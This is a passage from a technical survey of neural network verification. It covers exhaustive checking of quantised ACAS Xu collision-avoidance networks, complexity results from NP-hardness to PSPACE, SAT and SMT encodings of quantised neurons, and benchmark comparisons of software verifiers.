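| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 neurons | 7 layers of 100 neurons |
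| Same advisory as the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| Running all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |
| Running the property's 60 grid points | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| ReluVal on the property | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |

The large network has almost six times as many weights as the small one. Checking every input took 2.3 times as long on the large network, while ReluVal took 275 times as long. The exhaustive check used one processor core and ReluVal used several. The outputs from the exhaustive check can also be used to check any other property of the rounded network, adding only the time to test them, whereas ReluVal's time is for one property.

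But ReluVal covered every real-valued input within the property's limits for the network without rounding, while the exhaustive check covered the network with rounding, which is a different function. If an aircraft used the network without rounding, the exhaustive check would not cover inputs between the grid points.

The 60 points are also slightly too few, even for the rounded network. The property allows directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid points near that range are at −0.471, −0.314 and −0.157. A direction of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside the range, so none of the 60 points has that direction. Jia and Rinard correctly define the check as covering every grid point that an allowed input can round to, and the run over the whole grid includes the missing points anyway.

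Rounding the inputs can also reduce performance. Julian and colleagues found that their networks did better than the table in some simulated encounters, because a network's output varies smoothly between grid points while the table's jumps from one to the next. Rounding brings those jumps back. Jia and Rinard reply that the table performed well enough in simulation despite its jumps, though how any version performs over a whole encounter depends on the aircraft as well as the network.

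A finer grid would make the jumps smaller. Doubling the number of values for each of the five inputs multiplies the number of points by 32, so checking the large network would take about 28 seconds. Using ten times as many values for each input would take about a day on one core. For a network with many inputs, even the coarsest grid has too many points to check. If every pixel of a 28 × 28 image were rounded to black or white, there would still be 2^784, or about 10^236, images.

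The accuracy figures count every grid point equally. The large network, at 98.54% accuracy, gives a different advisory from the table at about 12,600 points, but the figure doesn't show at how many of these the aircraft needs to turn.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) ran five of the usual 45 networks on the lookup tables' grid points and compared the networks' advisories with the tables'. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of cases where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of cases where it was a turn.

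That is much worse than the 90% to 94% that Julian and colleagues report for their single large network on turning advisories. Part of the difference may come from the tables, since a network that learned one table well may still disagree with another. Boniol and colleagues used five tables with nearly 90 million states each, about 450 million in total, while Julian and colleagues trained on a table with 120 million.

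### Tables instead of networks

If a computer can run a network on every input, it can also store the outputs and look them up instead of running the network. For Jia and Rinard's grid, storing one advisory per point takes about 320 kilobytes, while the large network's weights and biases take about 250 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers. Storing all five scores per point would take 17 megabytes, so the network saves much more space if the system needs them. ACAS Xu does use the scores, averaging them over several possible intruder positions because the exact position is uncertain.

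Boniol and colleagues compressed the advisories in the full tables without approximation. They used binary decision diagrams, which look up an answer by checking one input bit at a time and store repeated parts only once. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, partly because the diagrams leave out the scores. They then turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code against every entry in the tables.

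They also checked the ten *Reluplex* properties on the tables. Four failed on at least one table, although solvers had proved them for some of the networks. An exhaustive check can show that a table violates a property, but engineers still have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

Other researchers make tables for single neurons. *PolyLUT* (2025) and *ExitLUT* (2026) are about networks for FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. A neuron with F inputs of β bits each has 2^(βF) possible inputs, so a table can replace its multiplications, sum, activation function and rounding with a single lookup. *PolyLUT* keeps the tables small by using fewer than 4 bits per input and limiting how many inputs each neuron has. A neuron with six 2-bit inputs, for example, needs a table of 4,096 entries.

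The tables for a thousand such neurons have about 4 million entries in total, because their sizes add up. But deciding a property of the whole network also requires finding which combinations of values can reach each neuron. These combinations depend on all the earlier layers, and finding them by exhaustive search still takes 2^(n·b) runs.

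## Why no method is known to be fast in every case

A checker that can run a network but can't see its weights must try all M allowed inputs to confirm a property. If it skips even one, it can't rule out a network that gives the same outputs on every input it tried but violates the property on the one it skipped.

Picking inputs at random helps little. If exactly one of the M possible inputs is bad, k different random inputs include it with probability k/M, so even a 50% chance of finding it takes M/2 runs.

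A very small network can fail on exactly one input. Suppose the inputs are 28 × 28 images whose pixels are each 0 (black) or 1 (white), and one of these images has w white pixels. A single ReLU neuron outputs 1 only on that image if it has weight 1 for each pixel that is white in the image, weight −1 for every other pixel, and bias 1 − w. On that image the sum is w + 1 − w = 1, and each changed pixel lowers it by 1, so the neuron outputs 0 on all other images. If 1 is the bad output, a checker that only runs the network may need 2^784 runs to find the violation, but a checker that reads the weights can identify the image from their signs.

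Reading the weights saves almost all the work for this network. Nobody knows a method that does the same for every network.

### What floating-point networks can compute

Ordinary floating-point networks can also fail on any single input we choose. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that four-layer networks can compute any function on a very wide range of inputs, with every sum and product rounded as on a real machine. For sigmoid and tanh, the range is all finite numbers in the format. For ReLU, it is all numbers with absolute value less than an eighth of the largest finite number, or about 4 × 10^37 in the 32-bit format. So if we take any safe function on this range and change its value at one input to an unsafe one, some network computes the resulting function.

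The main condition is that the first layer can give different outputs for any two different inputs, since later layers can't recover a difference that the first layer loses. Cosine fails this condition because, over a wide enough range, no network with cosine activations can give different outputs for zero and the smallest positive number. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) extends the analysis to hardware that adds numbers in other orders, and again finds that networks with most practical activation functions can compute every function on a wide range.

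A network with only four layers can still be enormous. There are 2^(2^n) different yes-or-no functions of n bits, and a file of s bits can describe at most 2^s networks, so some functions need a file of at least 2^n bits. In *Deep Neural Networks*, He and Papakonstantinou (2022) prove that, for large n, some functions need more than 2^(n−1)/n bits for the weights alone. They count bits because the number of neurons can understate a network's size. If weights can be arbitrarily long, a single weight can hold a large part of a function's table of values, and about 2^(n/2) neurons are then enough for any function.

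Networks that fit on a computer therefore compute only a tiny fraction of all functions. Even so, small networks can express problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so no known method can exploit a network's small size to check it quickly in every case.

### Turning a logic problem into a network

One such problem is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula is true if all its clauses are. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to each variable makes the formula true.

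Sälzer and Lange's proof that verification is NP-hard turns any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It needs three parts:

- Negation: "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- Clause: if s is the sum of the three literals, the clause becomes min(s, 1), which two neurons compute as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).
- Conjunction: n clauses are all true exactly when their sum is n, so "all of them" becomes ReLU(sum − (n − 1)).

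Take the formula (x or y or not z) and (not x or y or z). The network's values for two choices of (x, y, z) are:

| | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum for "x or y or not z" | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Clause | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Sum for "not x or y or z" | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Clause | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Output | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 |

The output is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The property "the output is 0 whenever every input is 0 or 1" therefore fails exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. In this example, six of the eight choices make the formula true, so the property fails.

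This network has five neurons, two for each clause and one for the conjunction. Negations need no extra neurons because the weights and biases handle them. A formula with n clauses gives 2n + 1 neurons, so the translation is quick. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Low precision doesn't remove the difficulty, because the weights are only 1 and −1. Alsmann and colleagues point out that the format needs only enough bits to hold the number of clauses, which is about 20 bits for a million clauses. Fewer bits are enough if each clause has its own neuron and further neurons combine the results two at a time with ReLU(a + b − 1). Every value then stays between −3 and 3, so three bits are enough for a formula of any length.

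If the format includes fractions, the checker also has to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose one clause is "x or x or x" and the other is "not x or not x or not x". Neither true nor false satisfies both, but at x = 1/2 each sum is 3/2, so both clauses and the formula's output equal 1. Linear constraints can require that x lies between 0 and 1, but not that it equals 0 or 1. The network therefore gets an extra output for each variable, 1/2 − |x − 1/2|, which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Two neurons compute the absolute value as ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x). The bad outputs are those in which the formula's output is 1 and all the extra outputs are 0.

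The same approach works for any digital circuit, since He and Papakonstantinou show that a few ReLU neurons can replace each "and", "or" or "not" gate. For example, a circuit can multiply two 1,024-bit numbers, both greater than 1, and output 1 if the product equals a given 2,048-bit number. The equivalent network has some millions of neurons, which is fewer than the number of weights in many image classifiers. Any input that makes the network output 1 is a pair of factors of the given number. RSA encryption, which is widely used, is secure only if nobody can find such factors quickly, so a verifier that was fast on every network would break RSA.

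### Hard networks with random noise

These constructions use simple weights such as 1 and −1, unlike the weights of trained networks. If the difficulty depended on those exact values, a little random noise might remove it.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tests this idea with smoothed analysis. An adversary picks the hardest problem it can, random noise changes every number in it, and the algorithm's running time is averaged over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used this method to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice, although it is very slow on some specially built problems.

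Soltanalian uses a network with one hidden layer and four neurons per clause. For each of the clause's three literals, a neuron computes ReLU(literal − 1/2), which is 1/2 if the literal is true and 0 otherwise, and the output multiplies this by 2/3. If k literals are true, these three neurons add k/3 to the output. The fourth neuron subtracts (k − 1)/3 if k is at least 1, so every true clause adds 1/3 and every false clause adds 0. Soltanalian also proves that rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. Fractional inputs therefore can't give a higher output than inputs of 0 and 1, and the network doesn't need the extra tests.

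The proof also uses a theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2001. Suppose we know that either a formula is satisfiable or every choice of values leaves at least a tenth of its clauses false. Deciding which of the two is true is still NP-hard. With 600 clauses, the network's largest output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 otherwise. The property to be decided is that the output never exceeds 190, so noise can change the answer only if it moves the output by at least 10.

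The noise on each weight and bias is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/2048. For 600 clauses, Soltanalian's bounds imply that the noise moves the output by less than 6 on average, whatever the input. Both the margin and the effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so a larger network is no more fragile. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8) for m clauses, which is less than 1 in 10^32 for 600.

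So no always-correct verifier can be fast on average over this noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly, which few researchers expect. Soltanalian assumes real-valued inputs and exact arithmetic, but the same margin separates the two kinds of formula when every input is 0 or 1. The result concerns networks that an adversary chose before the noise was added, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

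### Networks with few inputs

The 3-SAT networks have one input per variable, so a hard formula needs a network with many inputs. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have only five inputs. A method that is slow on networks with many inputs might still be fast on every network with few.

In exact arithmetic, a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n^(hd) regions. For the usual ACAS Xu networks, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, this is about 10^51, far fewer than the 10^90 conceivable activation patterns but still too many to list. The number of inputs appears in the exponent of this bound. A better method might instead take time equal to some factor depending on d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size.

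*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a verifier is very unlikely to avoid having d, the number of inputs, in the exponent of its running time. The proof starts from a version of the clique problem, which is to decide whether a group of n people contains k who all know each other. Checking every group of k takes about n^k steps, and every known method has an exponent that grows with k. The proof translates this problem into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. A verifier without d in the exponent would therefore find cliques much faster, which would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under this assumption, listing the regions is essentially the best possible method.

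They also prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help either, since estimating a network's largest output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard too.

These results are for exact arithmetic. In finite precision, a network with d inputs of b bits each can be checked by running it on all 2^(bd) combinations of input values, and a larger network only makes each run longer. Froese and colleagues show that this kind of running time is unlikely to be achievable in exact arithmetic. Both results can hold because a family of hard networks with few inputs needs more and more bits per input as the networks grow. For the five 32-bit inputs of ACAS Xu, however, checking every combination would take 2^160 runs, which is far too many.

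### How the question states the number format

So far the format has been fixed in advance. Alsmann and colleagues also consider questions that specify a network with exact weights and the width of the numbers to run it with, which can be any number of bits. They compare properties made up of linear constraints with properties written as bit-level formulas, which apply "and", "or" and "not" to whole bit patterns and test whether two patterns are equal.

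| What the question contains | Linear constraints | Bit-level property |
|---|---|---|
| A network that is already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights and a fixed-point width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights and a floating-point width, with the exponent's width fixed | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

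A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest in PSPACE, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXPTIME contains PSPACE.

The width matters because a very large width can be written in only a few digits. A width of "1000000" takes seven characters to write, but a single input value then takes a million bits. Each further digit makes the values ten times as long. A violating input may then be exponentially longer than the question, so it no longer counts as a short certificate. A network that is already quantised doesn't have this problem, because its file contains weights written out in the format, and an input value is no longer than a weight.

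Alsmann and colleagues motivate specifying the bit width as a numeral with the example of a trained network that comes with a recommended number of bits. In practice, the recommendation would be 8, 16 or 32, and at these widths an input to the network is short enough to serve as a certificate. The higher complexity classes describe the problem's difficulty as the width grows without limit.

For fixed-point arithmetic, a checker can handle very long numbers without storing them in full. It guesses the input one bit at a time, from right to left, and adds as in long addition on paper. For each neuron it stores only a carry, some rounding information, and whether the neuron is active, and it discards each bit after using it. The size of the carries depends on the weights and the number of inputs, but not on the length of the numbers. The checker's memory therefore stays polynomial even if the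 numbers are exponentially long, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

Floating-point numbers are harder to process this way. To add two of them, the machine first shifts the smaller one to the right by the difference between the exponents, and a checker that reads bit by bit has to store all the bits in between. If the exponent has 8 bits, as in the common 32-bit format and the 16-bit format bfloat16, the shift is at most a few hundred places. If the exponent width can vary with the question, the shift can grow exponentially with that width. Nobody knows whether another method could handle that case with only polynomial memory.

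### Is quantisation to blame?

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved the PSPACE-hardness part of these results in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020). They presented it as the first theoretical evidence that quantised networks are harder to verify than networks in exact arithmetic, and as part of the reason solvers for quantised networks could handle only much smaller networks than solvers for exact arithmetic could.

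The proof starts from logical formulas that alternate between "for every" and "there is", such as "for every x there is a y that differs from x". Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. The proof packs all cases into one very long number, with one bit position for each combination of values of the "for every" variables.

In the example only x is such a variable, so two bits are enough, the first for x = 0 and the second for x = 1. The network always outputs the pattern 01 for x. It takes the pattern for y from its input, and the input 10 means y is 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1. A bit-level property then tests whether the two patterns differ in every position. They do for the input 10, so the formula is true.

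For the false formula "there is a y that differs from every x", y can't depend on x. The network copies one input bit into both positions, so the pattern for y is 00 or 11, and neither differs from 01 in both positions.

With k "for every" variables, the numbers need 2^k bits. For k = 100, this width is a 31-digit number, which is easy to write down, but no computer could store a number with that many bits. The theorem therefore explains little about why 8-bit networks are slow to verify.

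Alsmann and colleagues correct two common readings of this result. Henzinger and colleagues proved PSPACE-hardness, a lower bound, rather than PSPACE-completeness. Alsmann and colleagues also argue that the extra difficulty comes from the richer language for properties rather than from quantisation, since verification with linear constraints stays NP-complete. But their own results show that bit-level properties alone do not explain the increase, because verifying them is also NP-complete for networks that are already quantised. The increase also requires a width that can be exponentially large.

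The network also contributes to the hardness. Henzinger and colleagues note that without a network, deciding whether such a bit-level formula can be true is only NP-complete, even when the width is given as a numeral. The formula treats each bit position separately, but the network can shift bits between positions, which the proof needs to build its patterns. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the formulas can express more than the combinations of linear inequalities that people usually want to verify.

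One entry for linear constraints needs a better proof. To show that the problem stays in NP when the width is part of the question, Alsmann and colleagues have to show that if a violation exists, at least one has a short description. They rely on a theorem that every solvable set of linear constraints has a short solution. But that theorem is about exact arithmetic, and a network that rounds is not linear, even after we fix which neurons are active.

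For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by 1/3 and then by 3, and outputs below 1 are bad. On the input 1, the exact output is 1, which is allowed. With four bits for the fraction, 1/3 becomes 0.3125 and the output is 0.9375, which is a violation. The exact constraints have no solution for this input, so we can't use a theorem about the length of their solutions to work out how long the violation in rounded arithmetic has to be.

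The problem may still be in NP, but the proof doesn't establish it. This gap doesn't affect the NP-hardness result or the result for networks that are already quantised, where every input is short.

### A finite problem with a proven cost

NP-hardness is evidence that verification takes a long time in some cases, but nobody has proved that it does. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, then verification has one too. Even if P and NP differ, verification might become slow only for networks larger than anyone would build.

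For at least one finite problem, we have a lower bound on the hardware needed to solve it. Stockmeyer and Meyer (2002), in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, consider a logic called WS1S, whose sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of them. One true sentence is "every non-empty finite set has a largest member". Büchi and Elgot proved around 1960 that WS1S is decidable. Stockmeyer and Meyer limit sentences to 610 symbols, so there are finitely many, and a circuit could in principle separate the true ones from the false ones.

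They prove that any such circuit needs more than 10^125 gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The known universe has no room for that many gates, even gates as small as protons. Allowing errors hardly helps, since a circuit that uses random bits and is right with a probability of at least two thirds needs as many gates for sentences of 614 symbols.

Stockmeyer and Meyer count gates because the running time of a program means little for a finite problem. A program could contain a table of all the answers and look each one up immediately. Counting gates includes the table, because it has to be part of the machine. Similarly, a table listing which networks up to a certain size are safe would answer every such question immediately, but someone would have to compute and store it.

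The proof works because short sentences in this logic can describe very complicated functions, such as the first function, in some fixed order, that no circuit below a certain size can compute. If a small circuit could decide all short sentences, we could use it to decide sentences about that function and so compute the function with a small circuit, which is a contradiction.

Nobody has found a similar proof for network verification. Any problem in NP has short certificates, and formulas with short certificates seem unable to describe functions complicated enough for this argument. When Stockmeyer and Meyer wrote, the best proven lower bounds for problems in NP were about three gates per bit of input, and they have barely improved since. Nobody has ruled out that a modest circuit could verify every network of a given size.

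### Hard classes and easy networks

Some 3-SAT formulas are easy to solve. If every clause contains a variable without "not", setting all the variables to 1 makes the formula true, and a checker finds the violation in one run, however large the formula is. Circuit designers routinely use 3-SAT solvers on formulas with millions of clauses, because these formulas tend to have structure the solvers can exploit.

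Restricting the network can also make a property easier to compute. In an input-convex network, the weights are limited so that the output is a convex function of the input, meaning its graph never bends downwards. For these networks, Froese and colleagues give a fast algorithm for one version of the Lipschitz constant, which measures how much the output can change relative to a change in the input. Computing this version is NP-hard for general ReLU networks.

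A particular network trained to recognise digits or steer an aircraft may therefore be easy to verify, but nobody has proved how often training produces a hard one. We can't assume a network is easy to verify if its supplier wants to hide a flaw, because cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, such a supplier can plant flaws that no efficient test will find.

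## Solvers that reason about exact machine arithmetic

A chip does arithmetic with logic gates, so a finite-precision network is equivalent to one large circuit. A solver can search for an input that makes this circuit violate a property, and a single deduction can rule out a huge number of inputs. The problem is still NP-complete, so solvers may take far too long on some networks, but on others they give exact answers even when there are too many inputs to check one by one.

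### One neuron as a circuit

For example, a neuron might take two inputs, a and b, each a whole number from 0 to 3, then compute 3a + b, halve the sum, round down, and cap the result at 3. Layers in a typical quantised network likewise compute a weighted sum, shift it to drop the lowest bits, and cap the result.

A circuit adds two numbers column by column, as we do on paper. To add two bits, it needs an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and an AND gate for the carry. A column that also receives a carry needs five gates.

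| Step | Method | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | Add a to a copy of itself shifted one place to the left | 4 |
| 3a + b | Add column by column | 9 |
| Halve and round down | Drop the last bit | 0 |
| Saturate at 3 | If the top bit is 1, set both output bits to 1 | 2 |

The second addition would take ten gates, but one of them only computes the bit that the halving drops.

The next step turns the 15 gates into a formula. Each gate's output gets its own variable, and a few clauses force that variable to have the right value. For z = x AND y, the clauses are "x or not z", "y or not z" and "z or not x or not y". An OR gate also takes three clauses, and an XOR gate takes four. Six of the 15 gates are XOR, so the neuron becomes 51 clauses.

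Suppose the property is "if a is at least 2, the output is 3". We add its negation as two more clauses, which require the first bit of a to be 1 and at least one output bit to be 0. Any assignment that satisfies all 53 clauses gives an input that violates the property. If there is no such assignment, the property holds.

A SAT solver looks for an assignment by setting one variable at a time and working out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and adds a clause that stops it from trying the same combination again. Here the first bit of a must be 1, so a is 2 or 3. If a is 3, the top bit of the sum is 1 whatever b is, so the output is 3, which is a contradiction. If a is 2, the solver tries both values of the first bit of b, and each leads to a contradiction. These three cases cover all eight allowed inputs, and the solver never has to set the last bit of b.

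The answer "unsatisfiable" therefore proves that the property holds, and many SAT solvers can write out their steps for a separate program to check. If the property is false, as with "if a is at least 1, the output is at least 2", the solver returns inputs that violate it, such as a = 1 and b = 0. Running the neuron once on these inputs confirms that the output is 1.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver accepts formulas about whole numbers or bit patterns and simplifies them using the rules of arithmetic. It translates them into logic gates, a step called bit-blasting, only when necessary. Floating-point operations need larger circuits than integer ones because they also require aligning the exponents and rounding the result.

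### Pruning the search with intervals

Before searching, a solver can compute a range for every value in the network. In the example, a is 2 or 3 and b is between 0 and 3, so 3a + b is between 6 and 12. Half of that is between 3 and 6, which always saturates to 3, so the ranges alone prove the property.

Intervals are usually too wide to do this for a whole network, because interval arithmetic does not track when several values depend on the same input. If a is between 0 and 3, interval arithmetic puts a − a between −3 and 3, although it is always 0. The extra width tends to grow with each layer.

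But wide intervals can still make the formula smaller. Henzinger and colleagues use them to replace a neuron with a constant when its sum is never positive, so its output is always 0, or when its sum is always above the upper limit, so its output is always that limit. They also use the intervals to find how many bits each sum needs. Adding 784 products of 6-bit numbers could take 23 bits, but if the sum always lies between −100 and 300, ten are enough.

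A third technique reuses multiplications. If the solver has already computed 3x, it can get 6x by shifting that result left by one bit.

In 2020 they tested these techniques on a 6-bit network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and ten outputs. It has 52,650 weights and biases, so at roughly a hundred gates per weight its circuit would have about five million gates. They checked robustness around a given image, allowing every pixel to change by up to a fixed number of steps. The table shows how many images the same SAT solver settled with the old and new encodings, by finding either a proof or a violation.

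| Largest change per pixel | Digits, old encoding | Digits, new encoding | Clothing, old encoding | Clothing, new encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 | 44 of 87 | 76 of 87 |
| 2 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 | 7 of 90 | 73 of 90 |
| 3 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 | 1 of 43 | 27 of 43 |
| 4 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 | 0 of 44 | 18 of 44 |

Even in the first row, each picture has up to 10^374 images to cover. For the digits, the new encoding took a median of 5 seconds on the cases it solved.

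Henzinger and colleagues report a speed-up of more than a thousandfold, but their baseline is the old encoding with an older SAT solver, which took a median of 8,803 seconds. With the newer SAT solver, the old encoding took a median of 2,798 seconds, about 560 times as long as the new encoding. The ratio of means is only 44. These times exclude unsolved cases, however, and the old encoding solved few of the harder ones, so a comparison on the same images would probably favour the new encoding more.

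Almost all of the improvement came from using intervals to simplify neurons. With all the techniques, the solver settled 318 of the 391 digit cases. It settled 316 without the reuse of multiplications and 315 without the shorter sums, but only 88 without the simplification of neurons, fewer than the 115 it settled with the old encoding. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the other two techniques link more variables together, which makes it harder for the solver to find violations through its quick initial guesses.

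### Checking the network's code

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) starts from C code. One statement before the network limits its inputs, and another after it describes acceptable outputs. ESBMC, a tool for finding bugs in C programs, turns the code into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver.

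The tests used two small networks at 8, 16 and 32 bits of precision. One identifies species of iris from four measurements, and the other recognises vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images. ESBMC settled all 156 questions, finding that the property held in 94 and failed in 62. Intervals from a separate program made some proofs up to a hundred times as fast, but they didn't help find violations. Without simplifying the formulas first, ESBMC ran out of memory on every question, even with 128 gigabytes.

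These networks use sigmoid and tanh. Sena and colleagues replaced both functions with lookup tables whose inputs were rounded to two decimal places. With one decimal place, ESBMC reported a violation that disappeared with two. With three, it ran out of memory on all 62 violated properties. The researchers confirmed that the violations they found also occur without the tables, but could not confirm the proofs by running the network. The proofs therefore cover a deployed network only if it uses the same tables.

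They also checked one property on all 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks. ESBMC proved it for every network, while Marabou, a solver for exact arithmetic, timed out on 13. But ESBMC had an easier problem than this suggests, because its 32-bit format used 28 bits for the sign and whole part, leaving only four for the fraction. If the inputs were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as Sena and colleagues describe for their method, each could take only 17 values. The five inputs would then have about 1.4 million combinations, which a computer could check one by one in seconds.

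### Whether robustness carries over to another bit width

Sena and colleagues describe a network whose output is ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y) and must be at least 2.7. At x = 0.749 and y = 0.498, the exact output is 2.745. In a format that keeps six bits for the fraction and drops any further bits, the output is about 2.69, which violates the property. With seven bits it is about 2.72, which satisfies the property. Six bits are also enough if the format rounds to the nearest value, since the inputs then become 0.75 and 0.5 and the output is 2.75.

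They then checked the iris and vowel networks at every width up to 32 bits. Some of the results changed several times:

| Robustness property | Holds at | Fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Iris versicolor, region 40% of the input range | 6, 8 and 12–32 bits | 7 and 9–11 bits |
| Iris setosa, region 50% of the input range | 6, 7 and 32 bits | 8–31 bits |
| Letter U, pixel range of 20 | 7, 8, 10 and 12–32 bits | 9 and 11 bits |
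| Letter A, pixel range of 20 | 7–13 bits | 14–32 bits, apart from two widths with no answer |

A proof at one bit width doesn't guarantee robustness at a larger or smaller one. Most results stopped changing above about 14 bits, and Sena and colleagues suggest that the unstable properties were close to the limit of what the network could tolerate. Henzinger and colleagues describe 2020 work in which Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner built a network that met or violated its specification depending on the precision, and saw the same effect in networks used in practice.

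*QEBVerif* (2022) suggests that networks tend to become less robust with fewer bits, because rounding can magnify a small change in the input. But the iris network passed every robustness check with 6 bits. Its format had no bits for the fraction, so an input between 0 and 1 could only be 0 or 1, and rounding probably removed most of the small changes to the input. A network that ignores its input is perfectly robust, so proving that a network is robust is of little use unless it is also accurate.

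### A test with known answers

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs. The programs range from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and about half violate their property. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

For programs with a single 32-bit input, the researchers mostly found the right answer by checking every possible input. One of these programs computes softsign, x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the program returns 0.9375 at 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger input, so it isn't monotone.

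On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. These are the results for the tools' 2024 versions:

| Tool | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

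Most of the wrong answers were false alarms. If a tool reports the violating input, an engineer can identify a false alarm by running the program on that input. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious, because each time it declared a faulty program safe.

Many of CBMC's false alarms occurred because it allowed functions such as tanh to return almost any value. When Manino and colleagues added code for these functions, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25, and its correct answers fell from 371 to 354. After the same change, CPAChecker's wrong answers rose from 0 to 17.

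The tools averaged 42% correct answers on single layers, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. One category consists of logic formulas turned into networks, much like the 3-SAT networks described earlier. ESBMC solved all of those with five variables, a few with eight and none with more. Even a formula with thirteen variables has only 8,192 truth assignments, so a SAT solver would settle the original almost immediately. Most of the difficulty comes from the floating-point arithmetic that the translation adds.

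Another category contains 96 programs whose networks take one 32-bit input. ESBMC solved 6 of them and CBMC solved 45. The researchers had already found all the answers by running each network on every number in its training range, about two billion in total. With so few inputs, testing them all is simpler and more reliable than using these solvers.

An earlier version of the benchmark joined the 2024 edition of the annual software verification competition, and tool authors fixed many errors before the event. Manino and colleagues, who also develop ESBMC, ran yearly versions of that tool on the new benchmark. Wrong answers fell from 295 in the 2023 version to none in 2024, after the benchmark exposed a bug in an unrelated part of the tool. Correct answers also fell, from 436 to 162, but many of the earlier ones were probably luck, since the faulty version reported most programs as safe. The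 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong. The new benchmark joined the competition in 2026 and has had a smaller effect so far.

### Tools that assume exact arithmetic

Most research on network verification uses exact arithmetic, and its tools compete in a separate annual event, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 event, which again compared the tools' speed and the sizes of problem they could handle.

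The best of these tools can check robustness for networks with more than a million neurons. In exact real arithmetic, ReLU has two straight pieces, so a tool can bound a whole layer with linear functions and split a neuron into cases only where the bounds are too loose. In a 6-bit format, ReLU becomes a staircase with up to 64 steps, which linear methods handle badly.

| Method | Size reached | What a proof covers |
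|---|---|---|
| Bit-level solving of a quantised network | 52,650 weights and biases | The network in its own integer arithmetic |
| Verification of C code | At most a few hundred neurons in practical networks | The code, if the compiler and mathematical functions behave as the tool assumes |
| Exact-arithmetic tools | Over a million neurons | An idealised network that never rounds |

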